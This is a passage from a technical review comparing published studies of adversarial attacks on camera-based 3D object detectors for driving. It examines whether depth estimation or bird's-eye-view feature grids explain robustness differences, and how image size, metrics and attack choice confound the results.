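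The benefit of accurate depth depends on the attack method as well as the budget. Under single-step FGSM, BEVDepth stays 3.5 to 3.9 points ahead of BEVDet from ε = 0.1 to ε = 4 and loses its lead only at ε = 8, where BEVDet scores 9.2 and BEVDepth 9.1. The FGSM results alone would suggest that accurate depth helps at almost any budget.

BEVDepth's advantage is also clearest where the attack is least threatening, at the very small budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding would erase a change of 0.2. An attacker can partly get around this by changing some pixels by 1 before the detector shrinks the image.

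Much of the 40% gain that Xie and colleagues find with ε = 5 could come from their weakest attacks. Their average includes attacks of only five steps as well as attacks of up to 50, and the steps are so small that five of them can change a pixel value by at most 0.5, apart from the initial noise. Their attack also stops once no prediction matches a true object, whereas Zhu and colleagues maximise the whole training loss. The two studies are compatible if accurate depth delays a detector's failure without preventing it.

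### FCOS3D against PGD-Det

The monocular pair is closer. PGD-Det has an average adversarial NDS of 0.1441 and FCOS3D has 0.1339, a gain of 8%, of which almost half is a head start on clean images. Xie and colleagues describe a "consistent robustness improvement across all attack types", but their own results are less tidy. They also ran FGSM, AutoPGD and the C&W attack, a slower optimisation method named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner:

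| Attack | FCOS3D, NDS | PGD-Det, NDS | FCOS3D, mAP | PGD-Det, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, class | 0.1536 | 0.1696 | 0.0861 | 0.0947 |
| Pixel, location | 0.1103 | 0.1105 | 0.0524 | 0.0694 |
| Patch, class | 0.1225 | 0.1126 | 0.0543 | 0.0612 |
| Patch, location | 0.1296 | 0.1621 | 0.0799 | 0.1049 |
| FGSM, class | 0.1712 | 0.1848 | 0.1104 | 0.0865 |
| FGSM, location | 0.1583 | 0.1606 | 0.0942 | 0.0960 |
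| C&W, class | 0.1119 | 0.1585 | 0.0730 | 0.0924 |
| C&W, location | 0.1217 | 0.1485 | 0.0632 | 0.0761 |
| AutoPGD | 0.1562 | 0.1700 | 0.0507 | 0.0544 |

In NDS, the two detectors tie under pixel attacks on location, and PGD-Det does worse under patch attacks on the class. PGD-Det's advantage in mAP is consistent across the four main settings, but it does not hold under FGSM attacks on the class. Xie and colleagues used one random seed and a small set of scenes, so the smallest differences may be noise.

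Taken together, the results do favour PGD-Det over FCOS3D. This pair has an advantage over the other one as evidence because neither detector learns from LiDAR depth maps, so PGD-Det's gain can't come from an extra sensor during training. PGD-Det also has only 2% more parameters than FCOS3D (56.2 against 55.1 million).

PGD-Det's advantage over FCOS3D under attack could come from how it ranks boxes rather than from more accurate depth. It ranks them partly by depth confidence, so a box whose depth an attack has made uncertain drops down the list. This can raise mAP even if the estimated distances are no better than FCOS3D's. Under FGSM on location, PGD-Det's average translation error is larger than FCOS3D's, at 1.03 m against 0.96 m.

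### What comes with better depth

Xie and colleagues write that BEVDet and BEVDepth differ only in their depth estimation modules. But those modules differ in several ways, any of which could affect robustness.

The simplest alternative explanation for BEVDepth's greater robustness is its size. BEVDepth has about 5 million more parameters than BEVDet with the same backbone, and Xie and colleagues find that larger backbones make detectors more robust. Moving BEVDet from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 raises its adversarial NDS by 0.020, nearly half of the 0.042 gap between BEVDet-R50 and BEVDepth-R50. But size can't be the whole explanation, because BEVDepth-R50's adversarial NDS is 18% higher than BEVDet-R101's, even though BEVDepth-R50 has 53.1 million parameters and BEVDet-R101 has 67.2 million.

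The camera parameters that BEVDepth's depth branch receives are harder to rule out, because an attacker who changes pixels cannot change them. The refinement module could also help by correcting misplaced features, but that would make the detector more robust to bad depth, not make its depth more accurate.

The step-by-step comparison that Li and colleagues made on clean images provides the design for a proper test. Attacking the version with LiDAR supervision but without the other two changes would show how much supervision contributes to robustness. It would not quite isolate the effect of depth accuracy, because supervision also gives the network a second task to learn, which may itself change how easy the network is to fool.

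### The multitask explanation

The best-known argument for this comes from Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They consider a network with one shared backbone and M outputs, such as segmentation and depth, and an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over all of them. For a small perturbation, the largest possible increase in this loss is proportional to the size of its gradient with respect to the image. That gradient is the average of the gradients of the M individual losses, which partly cancel if they point in different directions.

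Suppose all the gradients have the same typical size and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The result that Mao and colleagues prove then simplifies to

vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (M − 1)·ρ) / M )

For two unrelated tasks (M = 2, ρ = 0) this is 0.71, so the attack raises the average loss 29% less than it would with one task. With ρ = 0.5 the reduction is 13%, and with ρ = 1 there is no reduction, because the second task is then a copy of the first.

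Depth estimation does not fit the theory well. When Mao and colleagues added tasks to a network one by one, the gradient generally shrank, but it grew when they added depth estimation. They attribute this to the large range of values that depth can take, which produces large losses and gradients. BEVDepth might avoid this problem because it predicts probabilities over depth bins.

A more serious obstacle is that the theory describes an attack on all tasks together. The attacks by Xie and colleagues target the detector's boxes or classes and ignore its depth loss, so the depth task contributes no gradients that could cancel the others. For attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues offer experiments instead of theory. On Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, they trained a network for each of 110 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks, then attacked only the main task with 50 steps of PGD at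 ε = 4. The auxiliary task helped in 90 of the 110 cases, and the average improvement across all 110 was 10%. Two of their eleven tasks were forms of depth estimation. As auxiliary tasks, these helped in 15 of 20 cases, and one of them improved segmentation under attack by 45%.

The benefit was smaller on street scenes. Adding depth estimation to a segmentation network raised its overlap score from 15.75 to 16.01 out of 100 when PGD attacked both tasks. The gain was larger when the networks also had adversarial training, meaning they were trained on attacked images. Adding depth estimation then raised the overlap score from 17.05 to 19.45 under an attack aimed directly at that score.

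These results make the multitask explanation plausible for BEVDepth, but its architecture differs from that of the networks Mao and colleagues studied. Deleting the depth output from those networks after training would not change the segmentation. BEVDepth uses its depth output to place every feature, so the extra task also gives the attacker something to exploit.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) also challenge the general claim in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*. They report that blindly adding auxiliary tasks or adjusting task weights gives "a false sense of robustness". They find that the choice of task matters, which leaves open whether depth is a good choice for a 3D detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still treats the benefit as established, describing the positive effects as quite well explored.

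Later work has had more success by combining auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) does this and reports 56.21% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, ahead of eight other forms of adversarial training. The BEVDepth models in both robustness studies had no adversarial training, so any protection from their extra task comes without the method that made the later results convincing.

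## The case that bird's-eye-view features matter more than depth

BEVDet and BEVDepth fail almost equally badly under a strong pixel attack, although BEVDepth estimates depth far more accurately. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to redundant features in the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid that both detectors build. If they are right, BEVFormer, which has a BEV grid but no depth branch, should also be fragile, and DETR3D, which has no grid, should be more robust.

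### How empty space could help an attacker

A bird's-eye-view grid of 200 × 200 squares, each 0.5 m wide, covers 100 × 100 m. A car 4.6 m long and 1.9 m wide takes up about 35 of the 40,000 squares, so thirty cars would fill less than 3% of the map. The other squares contain road, buildings or other background, but each has a full feature vector, and the later stages of the detector search all of them for objects. An attacker who makes a few of these squares look occupied causes the detector to draw boxes where there are no objects.

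False boxes can sharply lower average precision (AP) without changing the correct boxes. Suppose a detector finds the only car in the test set and gives it a score of 0.6. If an attack adds nine false boxes with higher scores, only one of the top ten boxes is correct. nuScenes counts the resulting precision of 10% as zero, so AP falls from 1 to 0 even though the car's box is still perfect. The five error terms in NDS cover only matched boxes, so they do not change, and NDS falls from 1 to 0.5.

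### Seven detectors in three groups

Zhu and colleagues attacked seven detectors on the nuScenes validation set, in three groups that each include models with and without a BEV grid. FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth are convolutional networks, DETR3D and BEVFormer are Transformers, and the other two models use LiDAR as well as cameras. The researchers kept the five camera-only detectors similar in size, between 48 and 60 million parameters, because larger models tend to be more robust.

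These are the results for ten steps of PGD at ε = 1, out of 100:

| Detector | BEV grid | Depth | Clean NDS | NDS under attack | mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | one value per object | 37.7 | 19.1 | 9.3 |
| DETR3D | no | implicit | 42.2 | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| BEVFormer | yes | implicit | 47.9 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| BEVDepth | yes | depth branch | 40.4 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| BEVDet | yes | depth branch | 37.2 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

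Both detectors without a bird's-eye-view grid end with a higher NDS than all three detectors that use one. BEVFormer starts 5.7 points ahead of DETR3D and ends 4.2 points behind. It loses its lead at the smallest attack budget, ε = 0.1, where its NDS drops by 21.3 points and DETR3D's by 12.6. DETR3D then stays ahead in both NDS and mAP at every budget up to ε = 8.

The detectors rank differently across the groups by mAP. DETR3D's mAP is about half of BEVDepth's. DETR3D's NDS of 15.9 comes almost entirely from the five error terms, which contribute 15.0 points and are measured on the few boxes that still match an object. Within each group, the detectors without a grid have higher mAP, but DETR3D does not beat the grid-based detectors in the other group.

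Single-step FGSM at ε = 1 does less damage and gives a clearer result. FCOS3D keeps an mAP of 16.9 and DETR3D 10.4, ahead of BEVDepth (7.9), BEVFormer (6.3) and BEVDet (6.1). Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's 6.3 to PGD in their main text, but their full results list it under FGSM and give 1.6 for PGD, so the PGD figure quoted earlier is too high.

The models are not equally well matched in every group. DETR3D and BEVFormer share a ResNet-101 backbone and were trained with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and image augmentation. FCOS3D was trained for 12 epochs with almost no augmentation, whereas BEVDet and BEVDepth were trained for 24 epochs with a different optimiser and several kinds of augmentation. Zhu and colleagues consider the differences within each group insignificant, which is hard to accept for the group containing FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth.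 Image size also matters, since the high-resolution versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth close about a third of the gap to FCOS3D.

The most informative comparison is therefore between DETR3D and BEVFormer. One remaining difference is that BEVFormer also uses the BEV map from earlier frames. Zhu and colleagues built a single-frame version, but report its results only for reusable patches. Xie and colleagues ran pixel attacks on a single-frame BEVFormer-Base, which also had a lower NDS than DETR3D, whether the attack targeted the class or the location. BEVFormer's disadvantage therefore does not depend on its use of earlier frames.

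### Patches computed for each frame

When Zhu and colleagues optimised a new patch for every object in every frame, the detectors without a grid again came out ahead. The table shows NDS out of 100, by the share of the object's box that the patch covers:

| Detector | BEV grid | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 27.2 | 23.2 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| DETR3D | no | 26.9 | 23.3 | 16.8 | 12.5 |
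| BEVFormer | yes | 24.5 | 20.2 | 15.9 | 11.0 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 21.7 | 18.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| BEVDet | yes | 18.8 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 2.9 |

The mAP results show the same split at every patch size. But BEVFormer is much closer to DETR3D than to BEVDet, and at the 5% patch size it trails DETR3D by less than a point. The two detectors that do much worse than the rest have both a bird's-eye-view grid and a depth branch.

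In another test, Zhu and colleagues fixed patches in 3D to objects that two cameras see at once, again using a new patch for each frame. With 5% patches, the models ranked in the same order by NDS as under PGD, from FCOS3D at 22.2 down to BEVDet at 11.1. But DETR3D's mAP was 3.5, below BEVDepth at 4.4 and BEVFormer at 4.1. With 10% patches, DETR3D had the lowest mAP of the five, at 1.3. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their earlier findings still hold, which is true for NDS but not for mAP. BEVFormer also does better than DETR3D against patches that must work on many objects or frames, so the claim is strongest when the attacker can tailor the attack to each frame.

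### Where the damage arises

Zhu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which BEVFormer becomes weaker than DETR3D. They ran PGD on 200 samples at ε = 1 and measured how much it changed the image features from each backbone. The normalised mean square error, which compares the squared change with the normal size of the features, averaged 4.75 for DETR3D (standard deviation 0.29) and 4.80 for BEVFormer (0.27).

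The attack thus disturbs both sets of image features by about the same amount, and Zhu and colleagues infer that the difference in robustness must arise later, when BEVFormer builds its BEV map. They plotted one such map before the attack, after five attack steps and after ten. The attack produced stronger activations in areas without objects, and BEVFormer made many false detections.

However, disturbances of the same size can do different amounts of harm. In the earlier example of a car with the feature vector (5, −2), doubling the vector to (10, −4) and erasing it to (0, 0) change it by the same amount, but doubling strengthens the evidence for a car and erasing removes it. The attack on BEVFormer may have found more harmful directions in its image features. The account of the false detections also rests on a single plotted example, with no count of how many each detector produces.

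A test similar to the depth swap could provide stronger evidence. It would run BEVFormer on an attacked image, copy the clean image's features into every bird's-eye-view square that contains no object, and then run the rest of the network. If these redundant squares are the weakness, most of the lost mAP should return. The same test would work on BEVDet and BEVDepth.

Some of the false detections might be depth errors. In the earlier example, the squares at 10, 20 and 30 m along a ray all have access to the features of the same car, which is at 20 m. If an attack makes the square at 30 m look occupied, a false box appears in an empty part of the map only because BEVFormer got the car's distance wrong. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that BEVFormer is more sensitive to changes in parts of the image that contain objects than to changes in the background. This would be expected if many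 false boxes were misplaced copies of real cars, but also if the attack hid the cars. Counting how many false boxes lie on rays through real objects would help to separate the BEV explanation from the depth explanation.

### What this leaves of the depth explanation

Neither DETR3D nor BEVFormer has a depth branch, so comparing them holds the depth design roughly fixed. The comparison is reasonable evidence that a BEV grid can make a detector more fragile. It does not explain the results of BEVDet and BEVDepth, because they have both a grid and a depth branch, and either could be the cause.

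BEVDepth's NDS under PGD is 4.7 points below BEVFormer's, but this gap is weak evidence that the depth branch reduces robustness. The version of BEVDepth with larger images scores 11.0, only 0.7 points below BEVFormer, and even the standard version has a higher mAP under PGD than BEVFormer, at 3.7 against 1.6.

Neither study includes a detector that has a depth branch but no BEV grid. 3DPPE, the PETR-style detector with added depth prediction, is close to this design. Attacking PETR and 3DPPE in the same way would show how much depth prediction helps or hurts robustness when there is no BEV grid to corrupt.

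FCOS3D predicts a depth for every object but did well under per-object patches, which is evidence against the simple claim that estimating depth is the weakness. It also has the highest NDS and mAP under PGD at ε = 1. This may be partly because a wrong depth in FCOS3D moves only one box, while in BEVDet it moves features that the BEV encoder then mixes with those of neighbouring squares, though nobody appears to have tested this explanation. FCOS3D did less well in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

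PETR is a problem for the BEV explanation. It has no grid, but in tests by Xie and colleagues, PETR-R50 has a lower average NDS under attack than BEVDepth-R50, which uses the same backbone and has a grid and a depth branch. Leaving out the grid is therefore not enough to make a detector robust. Zhu and colleagues did not test PETR, and the only two detectors they tested without a grid or LiDAR both happen to support their view.

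### Attacks aimed at the BEV map

More recent attacks act on BEV features directly. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, designed a paint texture that hides a car from BEVFormer in a driving simulator. They rendered each scene with and without the car, then optimised the texture so that the features with the painted car resembled those of the scene without it. They also tried losses at other stages of the network:

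| What the attack targets | BEVFormer-Base, average precision |
|---|---|
| nothing (normal paint) | 0.618 |
| the whole BEV map | 0.612 |
| detection scores | 0.564 |
| features in the detection head | 0.471 |
| image features | 0.392 |
| BEV features around the car | 0.191 |

BEV features near the car are clearly a more effective target than image features. The attackers optimised the texture only against BEVFormer, but it also worked on Lift-Splat-Shoot, which has a depth branch. Lift-Splat-Shoot's overlap score for mapping vehicles fell from 0.509 to 0.253. An attack can evidently do serious damage to a model that estimates depth without being designed to corrupt those estimates.

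Lyu and colleagues' attack on the whole map failed, which fits less well with the idea that redundant features are the weak point. They explain that the car occupies only about 3% of the map, so noise from the irrelevant areas dominates the gradient. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because Zhu and colleagues could change every pixel and didn't need to hide any particular object, whereas Lyu and colleagues wanted to hide one car by changing its paint. Lyu and colleagues tested only models with a BEV map, so their results don't show whether a detector without one would have resisted better.

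Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, come closer to testing the redundancy idea. They placed a patterned object beside vehicles in nuScenes scenes and optimised its shape and colours against BEVDet. With a plain grey cylinder, BEVDet's mAP was 0.2625. An attack on the vehicles' confidence scores lowered it to 0.1506, and adding a loss on their location lowered it to 0.1311. Adding a third loss, meant to cause false detections elsewhere by disturbing the whole BEV map, lowered it only to 0.1298. Disturbing the whole map therefore did little extra damage here, although an object that covers a small part of the image may not be able to affect distant squares of the map much.

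### Which detectors count as BEV models

Xie and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, reporting that BEV models are more robust than monocular ones against localization attacks, though not against classification attacks. Part of the conflict comes from how the two studies define a BEV model. Zhu and colleagues count only detectors that build an explicit BEV feature map, which excludes DETR3D. Xie and colleagues include DETR3D and PETR, so DETR3D's good results count in favour of BEV models in their study and against them in Zhu and colleagues' study.

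The effect of the definition is visible if one regroups the 13 single-frame models that Xie and colleagues tested. These are the mean NDS values under attack, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | BEV models as Xie and colleagues count them (11) | Monocular (2) | With a BEV grid (7) | Without a BEV grid (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, class | 0.135 | 0.162 | 0.118 | 0.164 |
| Pixel, location | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0.139 | 0.138 |
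| Patch, class | 0.141 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 0.140 |
| Patch, location | 0.173 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.167 |

With the stricter definition, the advantage under pixel attacks on location disappears, and the disadvantage under pixel attacks on class grows. The averages are rough because they include several versions of the same detectors, but they remove much of the contradiction.

Xie and colleagues mainly compare BEVDet, BEVDepth, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, all with a ResNet-101 backbone. These four detectors fall into the same categories under either definition. BEVDet and BEVDepth have a clearly higher NDS than the monocular detectors, FCOS3D and PGD-Det, under pixel attacks on location, but the monocular detectors are ahead under pixel attacks on class. The result for class attacks agrees with Zhu and colleagues.

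The two groups also optimise their attacks for different failures. Xie and colleagues compute the loss only on predictions that match a true object, so creating a box in an empty part of the scene does not help the attack. Zhu and colleagues maximise the full training loss, which also penalises confident predictions where there is no object. Their attack can therefore increase the loss by causing false detections, which they trace to the BEV grid. A detector with a grid could be good at keeping real cars in the right place, but an attack could still easily make it detect cars that aren't there.

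## Whether the benchmarks support a ranking

In the two main studies, detectors with and without a depth branch also differ in image size and training, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of depth. The detectors' ranking also changes with the score and the attack used.

### What differs besides the depth branch

Xie and colleagues mostly tested models as their designers had released them. These are the single-frame models with and without a depth branch:

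| Detector | Depth branch | Image size | Pixels relative to BEVDet | Class-balanced training | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | no | 1600 × 900 | 8.0 | one of two versions | 53.8 million |
| BEVFormer-Base | no | 1600 × 900 | 8.0 | no | 69.1 million |
| BEVFormer-Small | no | 1280 × 720 | 5.1 | no | 59.6 million |
| PETR-VoVNet | no | 1600 × 640 | 5.7 | yes | 83.1 million |
| PETR-R50 | no | 1408 × 512 | 4.0 | no | 38.1 million |
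| BEVDepth (two versions) | yes | 704 × 256 | 1.0 | yes | 53.1 and 72.1 million |
| BEVDet (three versions) | yes | 704 × 256 | 1.0 | yes | 48.2 to 67.2 million |

Every depth-free detector in this table receives at least four times as many pixels as any depth-based one. The study includes no exceptions, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of the depth branch from that of image size.

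Smaller images also make distance harder to infer, whether or not the detector has a depth branch. In the earlier example, underestimating a car's height by one pixel moved its estimated distance from 40 m to 41.1 m. In an image shrunk to a width of 704 pixels, the same car is only 16.5 pixels tall, about the height of one feature cell, and the same error moves the estimate to 42.6 m.

Class-balanced training, by contrast, favors the depth-based models, because all of them use it and most of the depth-free ones do not. It raises DETR3D's average NDS under attack by 11%, from 0.1758 to 0.1953, but its clean NDS by only 3%. That 11% gain is larger than PGD-Det's 8% lead over FCOS3D and about half of BEVDepth's 21% lead over BEVDet with ResNet-101. If other detectors gained as much, PETR-R50 would rise from 0.119 to about 0.132 and BEVFormer-Base from 0.159 to about 0.176. The gain is smaller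 in mAP, however. Class balancing raises DETR3D's average mAP under attack by only 4%, and under pixel attacks on classification its mAP falls slightly, from 0.0796 to 0.0766.

The effect of the backbone is harder to estimate. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 raises BEVDet's average NDS under attack by 19% but BEVDepth's by only 3%, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for a larger backbone. PETR's average rises by 28% with VoVNet, but that version also uses class-balanced training and images with 42% more pixels.

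DETR3D, the most robust depth-free detector, may also have benefited from depth training. Its clean NDS in this study is 0.4223, much closer to the score of the version that started from FCOS3D's weights than to the score of the version that did not. Its backbone had therefore probably already learned to predict depth.

### How much image size explains

From their high-resolution versions of BEVDet and BEVDepth, Zhu and colleagues concluded that the influence of image size was "nonessential". They compared these versions with FCOS3D. Comparing them with DETR3D gives a different picture. The table shows NDS out of 100 under ten steps of PGD:

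| ε | FCOS3D | DETR3D | BEVDepth, 704 × 256 | BEVDepth, 1408 × 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 37.7 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 33.6 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| 0.2 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 25.5 | 26.4 |
| 0.5 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

With small images, BEVDepth trails DETR3D at every budget from ε = 0.5 upwards. With larger images, it trails only at 0.5, 1 and 8, and leads at the other four budgets. The larger images reduce the gap between the two detectors from 6.5 points to 1.0 at ε = 0.5, and from 8.9 to 4.9 at ε = 1. They still have only half as many pixels as full-size images, so matching the image sizes completely might narrow the gap further.

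The results show that much of DETR3D's advantage in NDS disappears without any change to the depth branch. However, some of BEVDepth's new leads are under two points, and all these detectors find very little at ε = 2 and above, so the results do not show that BEVDepth is more robust than DETR3D. FCOS3D stays ahead of both versions of BEVDepth at every nonzero attack budget, so image size cannot account for its lead.

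### Attacked scores from 484 images

Xie and colleagues attacked only nuScenes-mini because fifty attack steps on each of the 6,019 frames in the validation set would have required about 300,000 forward and backward passes through each detector. The first version of their paper gives the size of nuScenes-mini as 484 images, or about 80 frames with six cameras each, which is 1.3% of the validation set.

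These attacked scores come from the mini set, so dividing them by clean scores from the full validation set mixes two sets of scenes. BEVDepth-R50's clean NDS of 0.4057 and attacked NDS of 0.1493 give the 37% quoted earlier. If the scenes in the mini set were harder and the model's clean NDS there were only 0.35, the ratio would be 43%. Zhu and colleagues used the full validation set for both scores, so their ratios do not have this problem.

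Such ratios also make weak detectors look better. Single-frame BEVFormer-Small keeps 50% of its clean NDS, the largest share of any model in the study, mainly because its clean NDS is just 0.2623. Its NDS under attack is 0.1315, lower than that of either BEVDepth model.

Comparing scores under attack directly avoids the mismatch, because every detector is tested on the same scenes. But a set of 80 frames contains few objects from the rare classes, and frames from the same drive resemble one another. mAP and the five errors give every class the same weight, no matter how few objects it has. nuScenes also sets all five errors for a class to 1 if the detector finds less than 10% of that class's objects.

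Suppose the set contains 25 bicycles and an attacked detector finds three of them, or 12%. The errors on those three boxes might contribute 0.025 to NDS. If the detector misses one more bicycle, it finds only 8% and that contribution disappears. DETR3D without class balancing leads BEVDepth-R101 by 0.0225, so a few bicycles or trailers could change NDS by as much as the gap between the two detectors.

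### What remains in NDS after an attack

After a strong attack, NDS can hide how little a detector still finds. Under AutoPGD, DETR3D has an NDS of 0.1373 and an mAP of only 0.0522. Its position error is 0.9419, its size error 0.5150 and its attribute error 0.4311. The heading and velocity errors are above 1, so they contribute nothing:

NDS = (5 × 0.0522 + 0.0581 + 0.4850 + 0 + 0 + 0.5689) / 10 = 0.1373

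The same calculation for all five detectors that Xie and colleagues attacked with AutoPGD gives these contributions to NDS:

| Detector | mAP | Position | Size | Heading | Velocity | Attributes | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Det | 0.0272 | 0.0151 | 0.0470 | 0.0184 | 0 | 0.0623 | 0.1700 |
| FCOS3D | 0.0254 | 0.0107 | 0.0504 | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.0662 | 0.1562 |
| DETR3D | 0.0261 | 0.0058 | 0.0485 | 0 | 0 | 0.0569 | 0.1373 |
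| PETR | 0.0047 | 0 | 0.0356 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0352 | 0.0880 |
| BEVDet | 0.0102 | 0 | 0.0360 | 0 | 0 | 0.0315 | 0.0766 |

(BEVDet's published errors add up to 0.0777, slightly more than its published NDS.)

Size and attributes provide 0.105 of DETR3D's 0.137, while mAP provides 0.026 and position 0.006. Neither size nor attributes such as sitting or standing indicate much about depth. Cars vary little in size, so a detector that recognises a car can usually give its box sensible dimensions even if it gets the distance wrong.

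Whether PETR or BEVDet ranks higher also depends on the metric. PETR has the higher NDS (0.0880 against 0.0766), but its mAP of 0.0094 is less than half of BEVDet's 0.0203.

The results of Zhu and colleagues contain a larger reversal. At ε = 1, DETR3D leads BEVDepth in NDS by 15.9 to 7.0 but trails in mAP by 1.8 to 3.7. It also trails in mAP at most other budgets:

| ε | DETR3D, mAP | BEVDepth, mAP | BEVDet, mAP |
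|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 34.7 | 33.2 | 29.2 |
| 0.1 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| 0.2 | 12.2 | 14.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

DETR3D has the highest mAP of the three without an attack but falls behind BEVDepth at the smallest budget. From ε = 0.5 to ε = 4, even BEVDet is ahead of it. The depth-based detectors therefore look more robust to this attack if judged only by mAP, but less robust if judged only by NDS at ε = 1.

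The 10% rule probably explains part of the reversal. At ε = 1, the five error terms contribute 15.0 points to DETR3D's NDS and 5.2 to BEVDepth's. DETR3D may still find just over 10% of the objects in many classes, but with so many high-scoring wrong boxes that its precision is close to zero. BEVDepth may have fallen below 10% in most classes while keeping better precision in a few. Precision and recall for each class would show whether this is what happened.

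For the dispute over depth, mAP is the better of the two scores, because a box counts only if its centre is close enough to the true centre. It is still an indirect measure, since false boxes and wrong classes also lower it. Separate AP values for the four match distances would be more informative. If an attack mainly shifts boxes by one or two metres, AP should drop sharply at 0.5 m and change little at 4 m. If the detector stops finding the objects, AP should fall at every distance.

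### Steps too small to use the budget

The pixel attacks by Xie and colleagues need all 50 steps to reach the budget of ε = 5. Their pixel scores are averages over attacks with 14 different step counts between 1 and 50, so at most one of the 14 attacks can use the whole budget. The scores therefore mostly measure robustness to perturbations much smaller than ε = 5.

The initial Gaussian noise may take some pixels closer to the limit, but random changes do much less harm. The patch attacks don't have this limitation, because fifty steps of 5 can move a pixel by 250, almost the entire range from 0 to 255.

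AutoPGD starts with a step of one fifth of ε, here 1.0, and can therefore reach the limit in five steps. Xie and colleagues ran it for ten. The table compares it with their ordinary pixel attacks on the class, assuming that they used the ResNet-50 versions of PETR and BEVDet and DETR3D without class balancing:

| Detector | NDS, PGD average | NDS, AutoPGD | mAP, PGD average | mAP, AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
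| PGD-Det | 0.1696 | 0.1700 | 0.0947 | 0.0544 |
| FCOS3D | 0.1536 | 0.1562 | 0.0861 | 0.0507 |
| DETR3D | 0.1700 | 0.1373 | 0.0796 | 0.0522 |
| PETR | 0.1256 | 0.0880 | 0.0559 | 0.0094 |
| BEVDet | 0.0806 | 0.0766 | 0.0377 | 0.0203 |

DETR3D drops from first to third in NDS, behind two detectors that predict an explicit depth for every object. This drop matters less than it appears to, because all three have almost the same mAP. Under AutoPGD, FCOS3D and PGD-Det lose over 40% of their mAP, but their NDS does not fall.

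PETR's performance drops the most under AutoPGD. Its lead over BEVDet in NDS shrinks from 0.045 to 0.011, and it falls behind in mAP. PETR's results under the weaker attacks seemed to support removing the depth branch, but under AutoPGD the two detectors are roughly equal. The AutoPGD test did not include BEVDepth, so it doesn't show whether accurate depth holds up under a stronger attack.

No single attack is the strongest against every detector, so the ranking depends on which attack a study uses. Under the C&W attack on the class, DETR3D has an NDS of 0.2765, far ahead of FCOS3D at 0.1119. DETR3D scores half that under AutoPGD, which puts it behind FCOS3D at 0.1562.

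An attacker can pick the most damaging method, so a detector's lowest score is an upper limit on its robustness. Across the class attacks and AutoPGD, the lowest NDS values are 0.1585 for PGD-Det, 0.1373 for DETR3D, 0.1119 for FCOS3D, 0.0880 for PETR and 0.0766 for BEVDet. This comparison still favours some detectors, because PETR and BEVDet have no C&W result and the scores for the ordinary PGD attack are averages over weak and strong attacks. The order also changes under pixel attacks on location, where DETR3D has an NDS of 0.1709 and PGD-Det 0.1105.

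### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A high score can also mean that the attack missed a harmful perturbation within the budget. PGD, AutoPGD and C&W all follow the gradient, so they can fail this way when the gradient is zero or points in a direction that helps only for a very small step. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A detector might give a car a score of 0.9 when a certain pixel value is below 103, and 0.1 otherwise. At a value of 100, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. But raising the value by 3 would hide the car, and an attacker who tried a few values would succeed.

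Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that many published defences had only made gradients useless to the attacker. Since then, several checks have become standard, and Carlini and colleagues (2019) set out many of them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*:

- Repeated steps should do more damage than a single step.
- A larger budget should never raise the detector's score, because the attacker could still use the smaller perturbation.
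- A very large budget should bring the score close to zero.
- An attack made with the target's own gradients should do more damage than one transferred from another model.
- Additional steps and random restarts should eventually stop lowering the score.

The single-step FGSM results of Zhu and colleagues fail the second check. DETR3D's mAP rises from 9.7 at ε = 2 to 10.4 at ε = 4 and 12.3 at ε = 8. BEVFormer's also rises, from 5.4 to 6.6, while those of FCOS3D, BEVDet and BEVDepth fall steadily. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise to a highly nonlinear loss, with which one large step in the direction of the gradient can overshoot the harmful region.

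Ten steps of PGD remove the problem for DETR3D, whose mAP then falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over the same budgets. At ε = 1, switching from FGSM to PGD cuts DETR3D's mAP by 83%, compared with 53% for BEVDepth and 45% for FCOS3D. DETR3D ranks above BEVDepth under FGSM but below it under PGD. FGSM therefore overstated DETR3D's robustness, and more than ten steps of PGD may lower any of the detectors' mAP further.

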